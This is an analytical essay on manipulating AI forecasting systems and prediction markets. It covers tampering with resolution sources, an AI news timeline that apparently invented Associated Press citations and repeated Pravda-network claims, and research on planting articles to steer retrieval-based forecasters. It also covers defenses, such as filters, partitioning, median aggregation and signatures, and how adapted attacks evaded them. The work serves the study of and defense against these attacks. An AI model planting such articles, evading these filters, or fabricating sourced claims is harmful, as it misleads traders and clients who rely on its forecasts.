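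404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared from the map after the bet resolved. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that bettors had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to profit by up to 33,000%. The institute said that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", and it removed a researcher's name from its website the next day. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, which the institute did not confirm. The accounts also differ on when the edit was made. 404 Media puts it on the morning of November 15 in Washington, and the institute puts it on the following night. Neither account shows that whoever made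 the edit had placed a bet or been paid by someone who had. The institute now marks the map while its staff are editing it, but a market that accepts any red shading before the deadline could still resolve on an unfinished version.

Bettors put more direct pressure on Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the Times of Israel. On March 10, 2026, he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. More than $14 million had been bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who had bet against a strike demanded that he change the report to say that only debris had fallen. One threatened his life and mentioned a loss of $900,000. Another offered a journalist he knew a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to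 change it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages.

Fabian did not change his report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved, and the Israeli police opened an investigation. Meanwhile, someone posted a forged screenshot on X in which Fabian appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted. The bettors probably meant it for other people arguing over the result, but an AI forecaster that searches X could have retrieved it as evidence.

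In the third case, Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 15, 2026, the station's reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after a similar jump on April 6. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than double the usual volume for each. France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering with a data system.

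*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) puts the winnings from two successful bets at $14,000 and $20,000. Euronews (2026) gives almost €30,000 for the earlier bet alone, so the exact gain is uncertain. It is also uncertain what caused the suspect readings. A widespread online rumor blamed a hair dryer. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a station beside a public road with a one-meter fence and no camera, so that would at least have been possible. Clubic reported in late April that the police had arrested nobody. By then, Polymarket had switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

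If somebody did heat the sensor, the attack cost almost nothing and paid tens of thousands of dollars. It also avoided most of the uncertainty in the cost formula, because a planted article works only if the forecaster finds and believes it and other people then trade on it. A false reading at the resolution source makes each contract pay the full dollar, so a trader who bought at 10 cents makes 90 cents instead of 6. A bettor who can influence the resolution source has little reason to manipulate the forecaster. But most bettors can't, because that takes an insider, a frightened reporter or physical access, none of which is needed to publish an article.

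### Polymarket's AI timelines

Bad sources can also reach traders without passing through a forecaster. Polymarket shows AI-written timelines on some market pages that list recent news and explain why the price moved. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. It found 353 web addresses attributed to the Associated Press that the agency said were not its stories. One entry with such an address contained the false claim that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028.

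The AI system seems to have invented those entries. Others came from real but unreliable pages. On May 23, a timeline included a claim, credited to the Financial Times, that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The link led to a site in the pro-Russian Pravda network, which had changed a Financial Times report that the two sides were "edging closer" into a claim that they had reached an agreement. The Tow Center counted more than 1,000 citations of the network on Polymarket, dozens of them labeled as coming from other outlets such as Reuters. If each citation was in a separate entry, about 1.5% of all entries cited the network.

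A manipulator could influence bettors more directly through the timeline than by misleading a forecaster, because the timeline appears on the same page where people place their bets. A respected outlet's name may also hide where a claim came from. The search results come from Linkup, a startup that sells web search to AI developers, so a page that Linkup returns may also reach the timeline. But Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report that anyone planted a page for this purpose.

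The Tow Center also didn't measure whether traders act on the timelines. The price movements in the entries are real, but that isn't evidence that the entries caused them. The system may have produced an event to explain a price fall that had already happened. Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and says they play no role in how a market resolves.

Polymarket's own social media accounts may reach more people. In August 2026, its main X account falsely claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require identification at city-owned grocery stores. Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you* reports that the post had 19.6 million views and that Polymarket used the attention to promote a market on whether he would open such a store. A forecaster that searches X could retrieve the post while answering that market's question.

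## Whether manipulation makes forecasts less accurate

Some economists argue that people who try to manipulate a prediction market make its prices more accurate on average. Similarly, planted articles left AI forecasters' average accuracy almost unchanged in Zhang and Stadie's tests on stocks, and improved it in one of Lu and Zhang's tests. But a market can correct itself because traders profit from other people's mistakes, while the AI forecasters' average accuracy stayed up for reasons that don't protect their users.

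### How a manipulator can help a market

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to the economist Albert Kyle's standard model of trading. The manipulator can only buy and sell, and publishes nothing. He wants the price to be near some target, perhaps because a government will act on the price, and will accept some losses to get it there.

This model is simpler than theirs but follows the same logic. A contract will turn out to be worth *v*. Before trading, *v* has an expected value of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*. Informed traders have paid to learn *v*. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to *v*, such as a hunch or a need for cash. The manipulator tries to maximize trading profit minus *w*(*p* − *t*)², where *p* is the price, *t* is the target price and *w* is how much weight the manipulator puts on reaching it.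 A market maker sees only the total of all orders and uses it to set the price at the best estimate of *v*.

The market maker doesn't know the target but expects it to be *t̄* on average. If each extra contract moves the price by *λ*, the manipulator's best order is

2*w*(*t̄* − *μ*) + *w*(*t* − *t̄*)/(1 + *wλ*)

The market maker expects the first part and subtracts it, so it has no effect on the price. If everyone knows that coal companies want a climate contract to trade low, the market maker already allows for that when setting the price. The second part, how far the manipulator's target differs from what people expected, moves the price. But it is unrelated to *v*, so it works exactly like extra noise trading.

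Noise traders lose money on average, and informed traders win it. If there are *n* informed traders and the noise has a standard deviation of *s* contracts, each informed trader earns on average

*σs* / ((*n* + 1)√*n*)

and the price is typically wrong by *σ*/√(*n* + 1). The amount of noise doesn't appear in the second formula because informed traders trade more when there is more noise to hide in. It affects accuracy only by changing how many people find it worthwhile to become informed.

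As a made-up example, suppose *σ* is 20 cents, *s* is 1,000 contracts, and learning *v* costs $45. Two informed traders would earn $47 each before that cost, and a third would reduce this to $29, so two take part and the typical error is 11.5 cents. If the possibility of manipulation doubles the noise, three informed traders would earn $58 each and a fourth would reduce this to $40, so three take part and the typical error falls to 10 cents.

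Hanson separates two effects of manipulation in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A manipulator who buys pushes the price up if everyone else's behavior stays the same. Accuracy improves because other traders behave differently when they know that manipulators may be around, and this improvement appears only as an average over many markets.

### What the argument assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

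- Other traders know that someone may be manipulating the price, and their idea of the likely direction is right on average.
- The manipulator's wishes are unrelated to the truth.
- Traders can learn more by spending effort or money, and the manipulator can't corrupt what they learn.
- Traders are willing to bet enough to correct the price.

The last condition has drawn criticism. In an early version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), Hanson and Oprea assume that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) calls this unrealistic. A trader who dislikes risk may see that a price is wrong and still bet too little to correct it. Risk aversion matters less when many traders can share the risk or each bet is small compared with a trader's wealth.

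Forecasts with a smaller average error can also do more harm if they are wrong about the events that matter most. For example, a market on terrorist attacks might get better at predicting whether an attack will happen but miss large attacks more often, because the people planning them trade to hide them.

### Tests in laboratories

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in 2006 by having people trade an asset that paid one of three amounts. They told half of the traders one amount it would not pay and told the rest the other, so the traders together had enough information to work out the payout. In some sessions, a group of traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the other traders knew this group would try to push prices up and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

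In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Oprea and colleagues then added observers, who couldn't trade and had to forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders got a bonus for each observer who made a particular forecast. These traders tried to move the price, but there was no evidence that the observers became less accurate.

Deck and colleagues thought these manipulators had too little incentive, because they still paid for their own trading losses. They designed an experiment to favor the manipulator. An asset was worth 0 or 100, and each of eight ordinary traders received a clue that was right two times in three. If six clues point to 100 and two point to 0, the odds of 100 are 2⁶⁻² = 16 to 1, so a price reflecting all the clues would be about 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, under a rule that rewarded them for reporting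 what they believed.

In 16 of the 20 rounds, one well-funded manipulator knew the asset's true value. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome, so trading losses didn't matter to them. These manipulators stopped the market from combining the clues, and they misled the forecasters. But they mainly distorted completed trades. Offers that nobody had yet accepted still contained useful information, which suggests that a forecaster reading a market should look at more than the last price.

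This experiment broke two of the conditions, because the manipulators always pushed prices away from a truth they knew and could lose money freely. It had only one session per treatment, so it also can't establish how often such attacks succeed. Active manipulators also made prices significantly less informative in another laboratory market, where closing prices identified the true state more than 90% of the time without manipulators.

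### Tests in real markets

Colin Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and canceled them before the race. The bets visibly changed the odds, but other bettors' reactions roughly offset one another, and the lasting effect was close to zero. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate election markets. According to Deck and colleagues, Rhode and Strumpf found that prices nearly always moved at first and then quickly returned to about their earlier level.

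Such evidence may understate what a careful manipulator could do. In a post about an attack that rapidly drove a price from 55 to 10, Bayesian Investor points out that an experienced trader would have moved the price patiently and at less cost. Sudden attacks are also the easiest for other traders to notice.

A trader with enough money may be able to hold a price for longer. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied trading on the Intrade exchange in the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential election. One trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost close to $4 million. The trader may have been trying to make Romney look competitive, or may have been confident that Romney would win.

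The strongest evidence against quick correction is a field experiment that Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported in 2025. They made trades that moved the price in 817 prediction markets, choosing the direction at random. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. The benefit that Hanson and Oprea describe is therefore most plausible in busy markets. A market that few people watch may have too few informed traders to correct the price.

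### Nobody profits by correcting an AI forecast

When a company sells a forecast to a client, no trader bets against it. If a planted article raises the forecast from 0.15 to 0.85, nobody can profit by pushing it back down, so the attack gives nobody a financial reason to do extra research.

If a misled forecaster bets on its own forecasts, the profit from betting against it may attract informed traders and make the market price more accurate. But the forecaster's own probability stays wrong, and its owner loses money to those traders. Tournaments don't correct the error either, because rivals benefit from leaving it uncorrected and the developer sees the bad score only after the question closes.

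A forecaster could still copy one part of the mechanism by allowing for manipulation in advance. Suppose a report of a resignation appears with probability 0.80 if the resignation has happened and 0.04 if it hasn't, a likelihood ratio of 20. If attackers also plant such a report on one question in ten, whether or not the resignation has happened, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.136, and the likelihood ratio falls to 6. A forecaster that knew this would raise a 5% forecast to 24% after reading the report, instead of to 51%.

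Making this allowance would limit the damage from false reports, but it would also make the forecaster respond less to true ones. In Hanson and Oprea's market, the additional noise makes research more profitable, so traders do more of it, which can more than make up for the loss. A forecaster without that reward only loses information. The models that Zhang and Stadie tested rarely questioned whether the planted event had happened, so they made little allowance for false reports.

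Planted articles also break the condition that manipulators can't corrupt what informed traders learn. If the traders who would normally correct a price use AI forecasters that search the same sources, a planted article can mislead them into trading in the same direction as the manipulator. The correction then has to come from people who check the claim some other way, for instance by calling the senator who has supposedly resigned. Nobody has good figures on how many traders follow AI forecasts, so it is unknown how much of the market could still correct the price.

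### An average that barely moved

Zhang and Stadie measured how planted articles affected accuracy by counting how often forecasts got the direction of a share price right. They used systems that search once and made sure the planted article was in the text the model read. They then split the questions by whether the share price later moved in the direction the article supported, which the attacker couldn't have known when writing it.

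| Stock questions | Correct without the article | Correct with the article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 in the main set | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Article pointed the wrong way (87) | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| Article pointed the right way (96) | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| All 74 from ForecastBench | 54.8% | 56.3% |
| Article pointed the wrong way (38) | 51.2% | 26.7% |
| Article pointed the right way (36) | 58.5% | 87.6% |

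The overall gain of about four points in the main set is small enough to be chance. It combines a very large loss with a very large gain:

(87 × 14.9% + 96 × 86.0%) / 183 = 52.2%

The forecasts mostly followed the article, so they were right about as often as the attacker, who was right 96 times in 183 (52%). If the attacker had been right only 30% of the time and the two rates had stayed the same, the forecasts would have been right about 36% of the time.

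Someone trading on these forecasts would have unknowingly made the bets the attacker wanted. A real attacker would also have less reason to choose directions at random. A trader who wants to sell overpriced contracts to a misled forecaster will push it toward the answer the trader believes is wrong. If the trader is usually right, most of the attacked forecasts will resemble the 15% row more than the average.

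Zhang and Stadie conclude that average accuracy can't reveal this harm. That is true of their stock questions, but partly because the direction of a share price over a few days is close to unpredictable. The clean forecasts in the main set were right slightly less than half the time, so they were no better than chance even without manipulation. Suppose a forecaster of elections is right 80% of the time, and an attacker plants an article on every question, choosing at random which outcome to promote. If the articles have the same effect as in the main set, accuracy will fall to about 50%, and the operator will notice.

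Average accuracy would probably also have fallen on Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market questions, because the attacker generally pushed against the market price, which usually means pushing toward the wrong answer. Even on stocks, the average size of the error in the predicted return grew by 0.27 percentage points.

### When an attack improves the Brier score

The forecasts from Lu and Zhang's standard forecaster were far too high, averaging 49% when only 15% of the events happened. Planting five articles that argued for "no" lowered its forecasts and improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. For the stricter forecaster, whose forecasts averaged 39%, the score improved from 0.184 to 0.177.

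A little algebra shows why. Let *b* be the forecaster's bias, meaning its average forecast minus the share of events that happened. If an attack shifts every forecast by the same amount *δ*, the average Brier score changes by

2*bδ* + *δ*²

When *b* is positive, a downward shift makes the first term negative, so the score improves as long as the shift is less than twice the bias. Putting in Lu and Zhang's average shifts gives a rough prediction:

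| Forecaster | Answer the attacker wanted | Clean score | Calculated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.250 | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Standard | Yes | 0.250 | 0.442 | 0.451 |
| Stricter | No | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.177 |
| Stricter | Yes | 0.184 | 0.407 | 0.432 |

The measured scores are all somewhat worse than the calculated ones, probably because the articles moved some forecasts much more than others. But the formula predicts the direction of the change correctly each time. The attack improved the score because it happened to offset a bias. The developer could have corrected that bias better by subtracting a constant from every forecast. Even the improved score was much worse than the 0.127 that a forecaster would get by always answering 15%.

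The improvement also hides serious errors on the events that did happen. One question was whether Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. The market probability was 83%, and the standard forecaster's estimate was 95%. After five planted articles arguing for no, the forecaster's estimate fell to 15%. The answer was yes, so its Brier score worsened from 0.0025 to 0.7225.

Lu and Zhang also tested an attacker who always pushed against the forecaster's own answer. The standard forecaster's score then worsened from 0.250 to 0.346, and the stricter one's from 0.184 to 0.372. So the same kind of article can appear to help or harm accuracy, depending on which way the attacker pushes and which way the forecaster already leans.

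A forecaster with no overall bias can't benefit this way. With *b* at zero, a uniform shift always worsens the score by *δ*². A shift of 0.13, the average that Lu and Zhang measured for one planted article, would worsen it by about 0.017, which was the gap between the best AI system and superforecasters in January 2026. Attacks should therefore damage scores more visibly as forecasters become better calibrated, provided the attacker targets enough questions.

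### Which measures reveal an attack

An attacker with money at stake will probably target only a few questions, which makes the attack hard to detect in the average score, even for an excellent forecaster. Moving one forecast from 0.15 to 0.85 on an event that doesn't happen adds only 0.0014 to the average Brier score over 500 questions. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, chance typically moves that average by about 0.009, more than six times as much.

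Lu and Zhang suggest comparing forecasts with market or crowd probabilities, which can be done before the question closes. This would have caught the attack in their Tether example, where the attacked forecaster gave a probability of 95% and the market 9%. But the planted article may also move the market, which would narrow the gap. And a company that bets on its forecasts usually bets when the gap is large, so it could mistake an attack for an opportunity.

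The measures that reveal an attack compare the forecast with the one the system would have made without the planted article. An operator who tests a system privately with false articles can also split the accuracy results by whether each article pointed toward the correct outcome, as Zhang and Stadie did. The split shows how far whoever writes the articles can steer the forecasts.

On live questions, the operator doesn't know which articles are false, but can remove each story in turn and forecast again:

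influence of a story = forecast with all articles − forecast without that story

Zhang and Stadie propose a related approach, tracing each forecast to the passages behind it, but they haven't tested it as a defense. Measuring a small influence by removing a story would take several runs, because forecasts vary between identical runs. The operator would also have to remove all versions of the story together, because taking out one of five planted articles leaves four that make the same claim. A real scoop can have as much influence as a false one, so high influence isn't evidence of fraud, but the operator can use it to decide which report to verify before anyone bets on the forecast.

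## Filters, isolation and proof of origin

Removing one story at a time can show which one a forecast depends on, but only after the system has read it. Other defenses try to keep planted articles away from the model, or to limit how far any one article can move the final forecast. Lu and Zhang tested three of these defenses on their small models, and Zhang and Stadie tested two on current models. Every defense stopped some attacks but did worse once the researchers adapted the attack to it.

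### Publisher lists and text detectors

The simplest filter is an allow-list, which discards articles from any publisher not on the list. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their corpus. Five planted articles from obscure sites then had no measurable effect on the standard forecaster, and its Brier score without an attack barely changed (0.248 instead of 0.250). But when the articles carried the names of publishers on the list, they reversed 77% of opposing forecasts, about the same as with no defense.

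The seriousness of that failure depends on where the system gets the publisher's name. In this experiment, the name was a label that the attacker could write. A system that records the domain it fetched a page from is harder to fool, because it wouldn't record a page on a new domain as Reuters even if the page claimed to be. Even so, Zhang and Stadie expect that an allow-list would admit paid press-release wires, though they didn't test one. An allow-list can also remove the only genuine source on a question, since a small-town paper is unlikely to be among the 2,000 most frequent publishers. Losing that source would barely change an average over 500 questions.

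A perplexity filter looks for machine-written text, which is often unusually predictable. Lu and Zhang's planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news, and a threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles removed every planted one. After a small change in how the articles were generated, the filter caught only 31%, and the rest still reversed 67% of opposing forecasts. Articles written by a stronger model may evade detection without any such change. Zhang and Stadie's text detector scored 226 of the 230 articles drafted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 within the range of genuine news. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't separate false reports from true ones, because honest publishers may use language models and people can write hoaxes.

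*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks for factual questions. The first groups the retrieved texts by similarity, using a different embedding model from the one used in the search, and keeps the largest group. The second discards texts that open by repeating the question. Together they cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 67% to 3% and added about 12 milliseconds per question. When the attacker reworded the texts, the success rate rose to 32%. A third check, which uses a language model to flag texts that contradict the model's existing knowledge, reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds.

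A forecaster would probably benefit less from these checks, because planted news can work without repeating the question. The third check also keeps any text that the model can't judge, which would include most reports of new events.

### A model that judges each passage

Microsoft and NVIDIA offer tools that screen retrieved text for hidden instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie built a similar filter from their test of whether models can spot a fabricated passage. The forecasting model judged each of the five retrieved passages, then forecast from those it considered genuine. In 5% of cases it considered none genuine and forecast from the question alone.

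The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles. Reversals on stock questions fell from 74% to 23%, close to the noise floor. On the ForecastBench stocks, articles that pointed the wrong way had lowered the forecaster's accuracy by 25 points. The filter eliminated that loss.

Because models can't verify recent events, the filter also discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles that the researchers used as a control. With no attack, switching the filter on changed 27% of the decisions a user would make based on the forecasts. Simply rerunning the system changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about nine percentage points.

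It also made the forecasts smaller. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on stayed that large and kept their direction. Part of this drop is probably chance, because the largest forecasts in any run tend to include the largest random errors. Accuracy on clean days did not measurably fall, but the systems were already close to chance on share prices, so this is weak evidence that discarding a third of the news is harmless. Accuracy could fall much more on questions that news helps to answer.

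Genuine articles with one altered fact were much harder for the filter to catch. It removed 35% of them, and these articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with the filter on or off. Since 17% to 20% of forecasts reverse by chance, an altered article adds only about 12 to 15 percentage points, far less than an invented one. The filter is therefore still somewhat useful against an attacker who knows about it, because the articles that get through are less persuasive.

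### Why a median helps

Isolation limits how many answers a false text can affect if it gets through. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the answers. Suppose one of six passages claims that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. If the passages are split into three groups of two, the false passage can corrupt only one answer, and the other two will still be Everest.

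Written answers are hard to combine because "Everest" and "Everest is the highest" have to count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts each keyword once per answer and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords. Larger groups of passages provide more evidence for each answer but leave fewer answers to outvote a bad one.

This design allows a mathematical guarantee. In a simple vote with one passage per group, if the winning answer leads by more votes than there are planted passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. Xiang and colleagues focused on cases such as one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer on 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and could guarantee none. RobustRAG cut the success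 rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

Forecasts are easier to combine because they are numbers, and a system can take their median. As a made-up example, suppose eight separate forecasts are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30. Their median is halfway between the fourth and the fifth. In the worst case, planted articles raise the lowest forecasts to 0.90:

| Forecasts affected | Median | Average |
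|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

If fewer than half of the forecasts are affected, the median stays within the range of the unaffected ones. Once half are affected, it can go almost anywhere. Even below half, the protection is limited because the median can still move within that range. If the unaffected forecasts run from 0.40 to 0.60, a single affected forecast may be enough to push the median across 0.5.

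Lu and Zhang made one forecast from each article, plus one from no article, and took the median. Without an attack, this improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because their forecaster's probabilities had been rising with the number of articles it read. One planted article reversed 18% of opposing forecasts instead of 56%. Five planted articles still reversed 52%, since there were only about seven forecasts in total. Questions with little reporting are the hardest to protect this way. If a search finds two genuine articles, there are three unaffected forecasts, including the one made from no article, and three planted articles are enough to match them.

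### Eight partitions

Zhang and Stadie isolated the documents before the search instead of after it. They divided the passages in their archive into eight partitions, using a formula that works like a random draw. Each of eight runs searched only its own partition, and the system reported the median result.

One document can sit in only one partition, but several can spread out. If an attacker plants *n* documents and each lands in a random partition, the average number of partitions with at least one is

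8 × [1 − (7/8)ⁿ]

because (7/8)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* miss a given partition. Four documents occupy 3.3 partitions on average, and sixteen occupy 7.1. There is also a 41% chance that four documents land in four different partitions, which could affect half the runs. But a document in a partition has no effect unless the search there ranks it among the five passages that the model reads.

The researchers also tested a combined defense, which applies the passage filter inside each partition. The first column of numbers below comes from the formula, and the rest are measurements:

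| Planted articles | Partitions occupied | Runs that retrieved one | Reversals | Runs with one after the filter | Reversals with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 1.0 | 1.1 | 15.4% | 0.04 | 10.6% |
| 4 invented | 3.3 | 2.9 | 38.5% | 0.02 | 10.6% |
| 1 altered | 1.0 | 0.7 | 11.5% | 0.4 | 6.3% |
| 4 altered | 3.3 | 2.4 | 16.7% | 1.2 | 7.1% |
| 8 altered | 5.3 | 3.7 | 18.5% | 1.9 | 14.3% |
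| 16 altered | 7.1 | 5.4 | 25.9% | 3.1 | 17.9% |

A single invented article reached slightly more than one run on average, which should be impossible if it sat in one partition. This probably happened because the system cut articles into 220-word passages and assigned each one to a partition separately. An operator could fix this by keeping all of an article's passages together.

Partitioning also makes a planted article easier to find, because it competes with only an eighth of the genuine news. Searches of the whole archive had found a single planted article on about 25% of a similar set of questions. With partitions, the one run that could find the article nearly always did. Partitioning therefore keeps the article from the other seven runs but makes it almost certain that one run will read it.

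Partitioning is a good trade-off against one article but a poor one against several. Zhang and Stadie report that it cut reversals from 82% to 14%, but this compares forcing an article into all eight runs with forcing it into one. When the systems did their own searching, one article reversed 20% of opposing forecasts without partitions and 15% with them. Four articles reversed 33% without partitions and 38% with them. The samples are too small to establish that partitioning made the systems more vulnerable to four articles, but it clearly didn't help.

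The other seven forecasts outvote a true exclusive that appears in only one partition, just as they would a hoax. Partitioning reduced the system's response to genuine new articles by about a third. It also changed 21% of decisions on clean days, compared with 9% for a rerun.

### The combined defense and its price

When the filter was applied inside each partition, four invented articles reversed no more forecasts than one did, and both rates were close to the 9% of forecasts that reversed with no attack. Sixteen altered articles raised the rate to 18%, which counts as beating the defense under a rule Zhang and Stadie had set beforehand. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from 42 questions and the gap between 18% and 9% could be due to chance.

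The drawbacks are more certain. On days without an attack, the combined defense changed 29% of decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each defended forecast took 48 model calls, 40 to judge passages and 8 to forecast. The expense is probably the smallest drawback. An undefended forecast with one call cost the researchers about 0.3 cents, so 48 calls should cost no more than about 15 cents, less than the 26 cents they spent on each forecast by their copy of the AIA Forecaster.

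Partitioning also requires control of the index, which nobody who searches the open web has. Bridgewater's and xAI's systems both search the open web, so they could use only the filter, the other defense that Zhang and Stadie tested. Zhang and Stadie suggest isolating sources instead, which could mean allowing each agent to read only certain sites. They haven't tested this, and an attacker with several sites could still reach several agents.

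*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of isolation for web search. A model answers the question from each search result separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of results whose answers agree, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked pages because a high rank is harder for an attacker to get. The paper's proof applies when there are many results and the attacker controls at most a fifth of them, and it assumes that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. The checker used in the paper was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one.

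Forecasting adds a difficulty because genuine articles often don't contradict a planted one. If a false report says that a senator has resigned, the other articles may cover her votes and speeches without mentioning whether she is still in office. The false report could then remain among the articles that appear to agree with each other.

### What a signature proves

Lu and Zhang call for signed feeds and verified domains because an allow-list would be much stronger if attackers couldn't forge the publisher's name. To sign an article, a publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. A certificate links the public key to the publisher's name. Verifying a domain shows which website a page came from, but that evidence is lost once someone copies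 the text elsewhere. A signature can be copied along with the text.

Proof of origin does not show that a report is true. As *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) puts it, trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, and someone who registers a domain can sign their own hoax. Signatures would have helped with some past cases of false financial news but not others. A signed feed could have exposed the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, if the hackers who controlled the Associated Press's Twitter account did not also control its signing key. A signature that covered the date would have shown that the United Airlines bankruptcy story was from 2002. Signatures would not have helped with the false report of a tariff pause, because CNBC and Reuters really did report it.

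The most widely used proof-of-origin system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its "content credentials" attach to a file a signed record of its origin, edits and any use of AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), creators choose whether to add these credentials, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a valid record can't reveal a change that nobody recorded.

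The credentials have security problems as well. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that someone can replace the trusted timestamp without detection, which matters to a forecaster that relies on dates. They also tested an AI image signed by a Nikon camera whose certificate Nikon had since revoked. One approved checking tool rated the signature valid and another rated it invalid, and neither showed the revocation. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They consider the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or financial disclosures.

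As of late 2026, content credentials are used mostly for images. Leica sold the first consumer camera with them in October 2023. Adobe's software and several image generators now attach them, and browsers and platforms are adding checks for them. *Dream machine* (2026), a book on the creative economy, also lists support in professional cameras from Sony, Canon and Nikon, including for news-agency photographers. Planted articles are text, however, and there seem to be no published figures on how much news text is signed.

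Until most publishers sign their articles, a missing signature is almost no evidence that an article was planted. Suppose a share *s* of genuine articles carry a recognized publisher's signature and planted articles never do. A planted article is then 1/(1 − *s*) times as likely as a genuine one to lack a signature. That ratio is 1.05 when *s* is 5% and 20 when *s* is 95%. Small publishers will probably be among the last to sign, so questions with little reporting would be the last to benefit from signatures.

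### Market anchors and an attacker who trades

The comparison with market prices that Lu and Zhang suggest, but did not test, can serve as more than an alarm. An operator can also blend the price with the forecast, so that the market acts as an anchor:

anchored forecast = *w* × market price + (1 − *w*) × model's forecast

Suppose the market price is 0.10 and its weight, *w*, is 0.8. A planted article that raises the model's forecast from 0.15 to 0.85 raises the anchored forecast only from 0.11 to 0.25. The market was far more accurate than the models in Lu and Zhang's study, so a heavy anchor would have improved their forecasts even without an attack.

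Anchoring the forecast to the market price helps less if the attacker also trades. Buying contracts until the price reaches 0.40 would bring the anchored forecast to 0.49. This is expensive in a busy market, where other traders will sell at an inflated price, but it may be cheap in a market that few people watch. An attacker who buys contracts to profit from the planted article pushes the price up anyway.

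The anchor can even amplify the attack if traders follow the forecaster. Suppose the article moves the model by *b*, the attacker's trades move the price by *t*, and the price then moves by a further *φ* for each unit that the anchored forecast moves. The anchored forecast moves in total by

[(1 − *w*)*b* + *wt*] / (1 − *wφ*)

With *w* at 0.8, *b* at 0.70, *t* at 0.05 and *φ* at 0.5, the total is 0.30, compared with 0.18 if nobody follows the forecaster. Few forecasters have that much influence, so a *φ* of 0.5 is probably far too high. The formula still shows that a heavier anchor gives less weight to the article and more to the attacker's trades.

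An operator could anchor its forecast to the market's average price from before the story appeared, which the story and any later trades can't have affected. But that price also leaves out any real news since then. A company that bets on its disagreements with the market can't anchor heavily, but it can check the story before betting when its forecast is far from the market price. Many questions that clients ask, such as whether a particular supplier will default, have no market.

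### Tracing the article

When a forecast looks suspicious, the operator has to find the article responsible. The operator can remove each article's summary in turn and forecast again. With 15 summaries and six forecasts per removal, this would take 90 extra forecasts, so the operator might run the test only on forecasts that somebody is about to act on.

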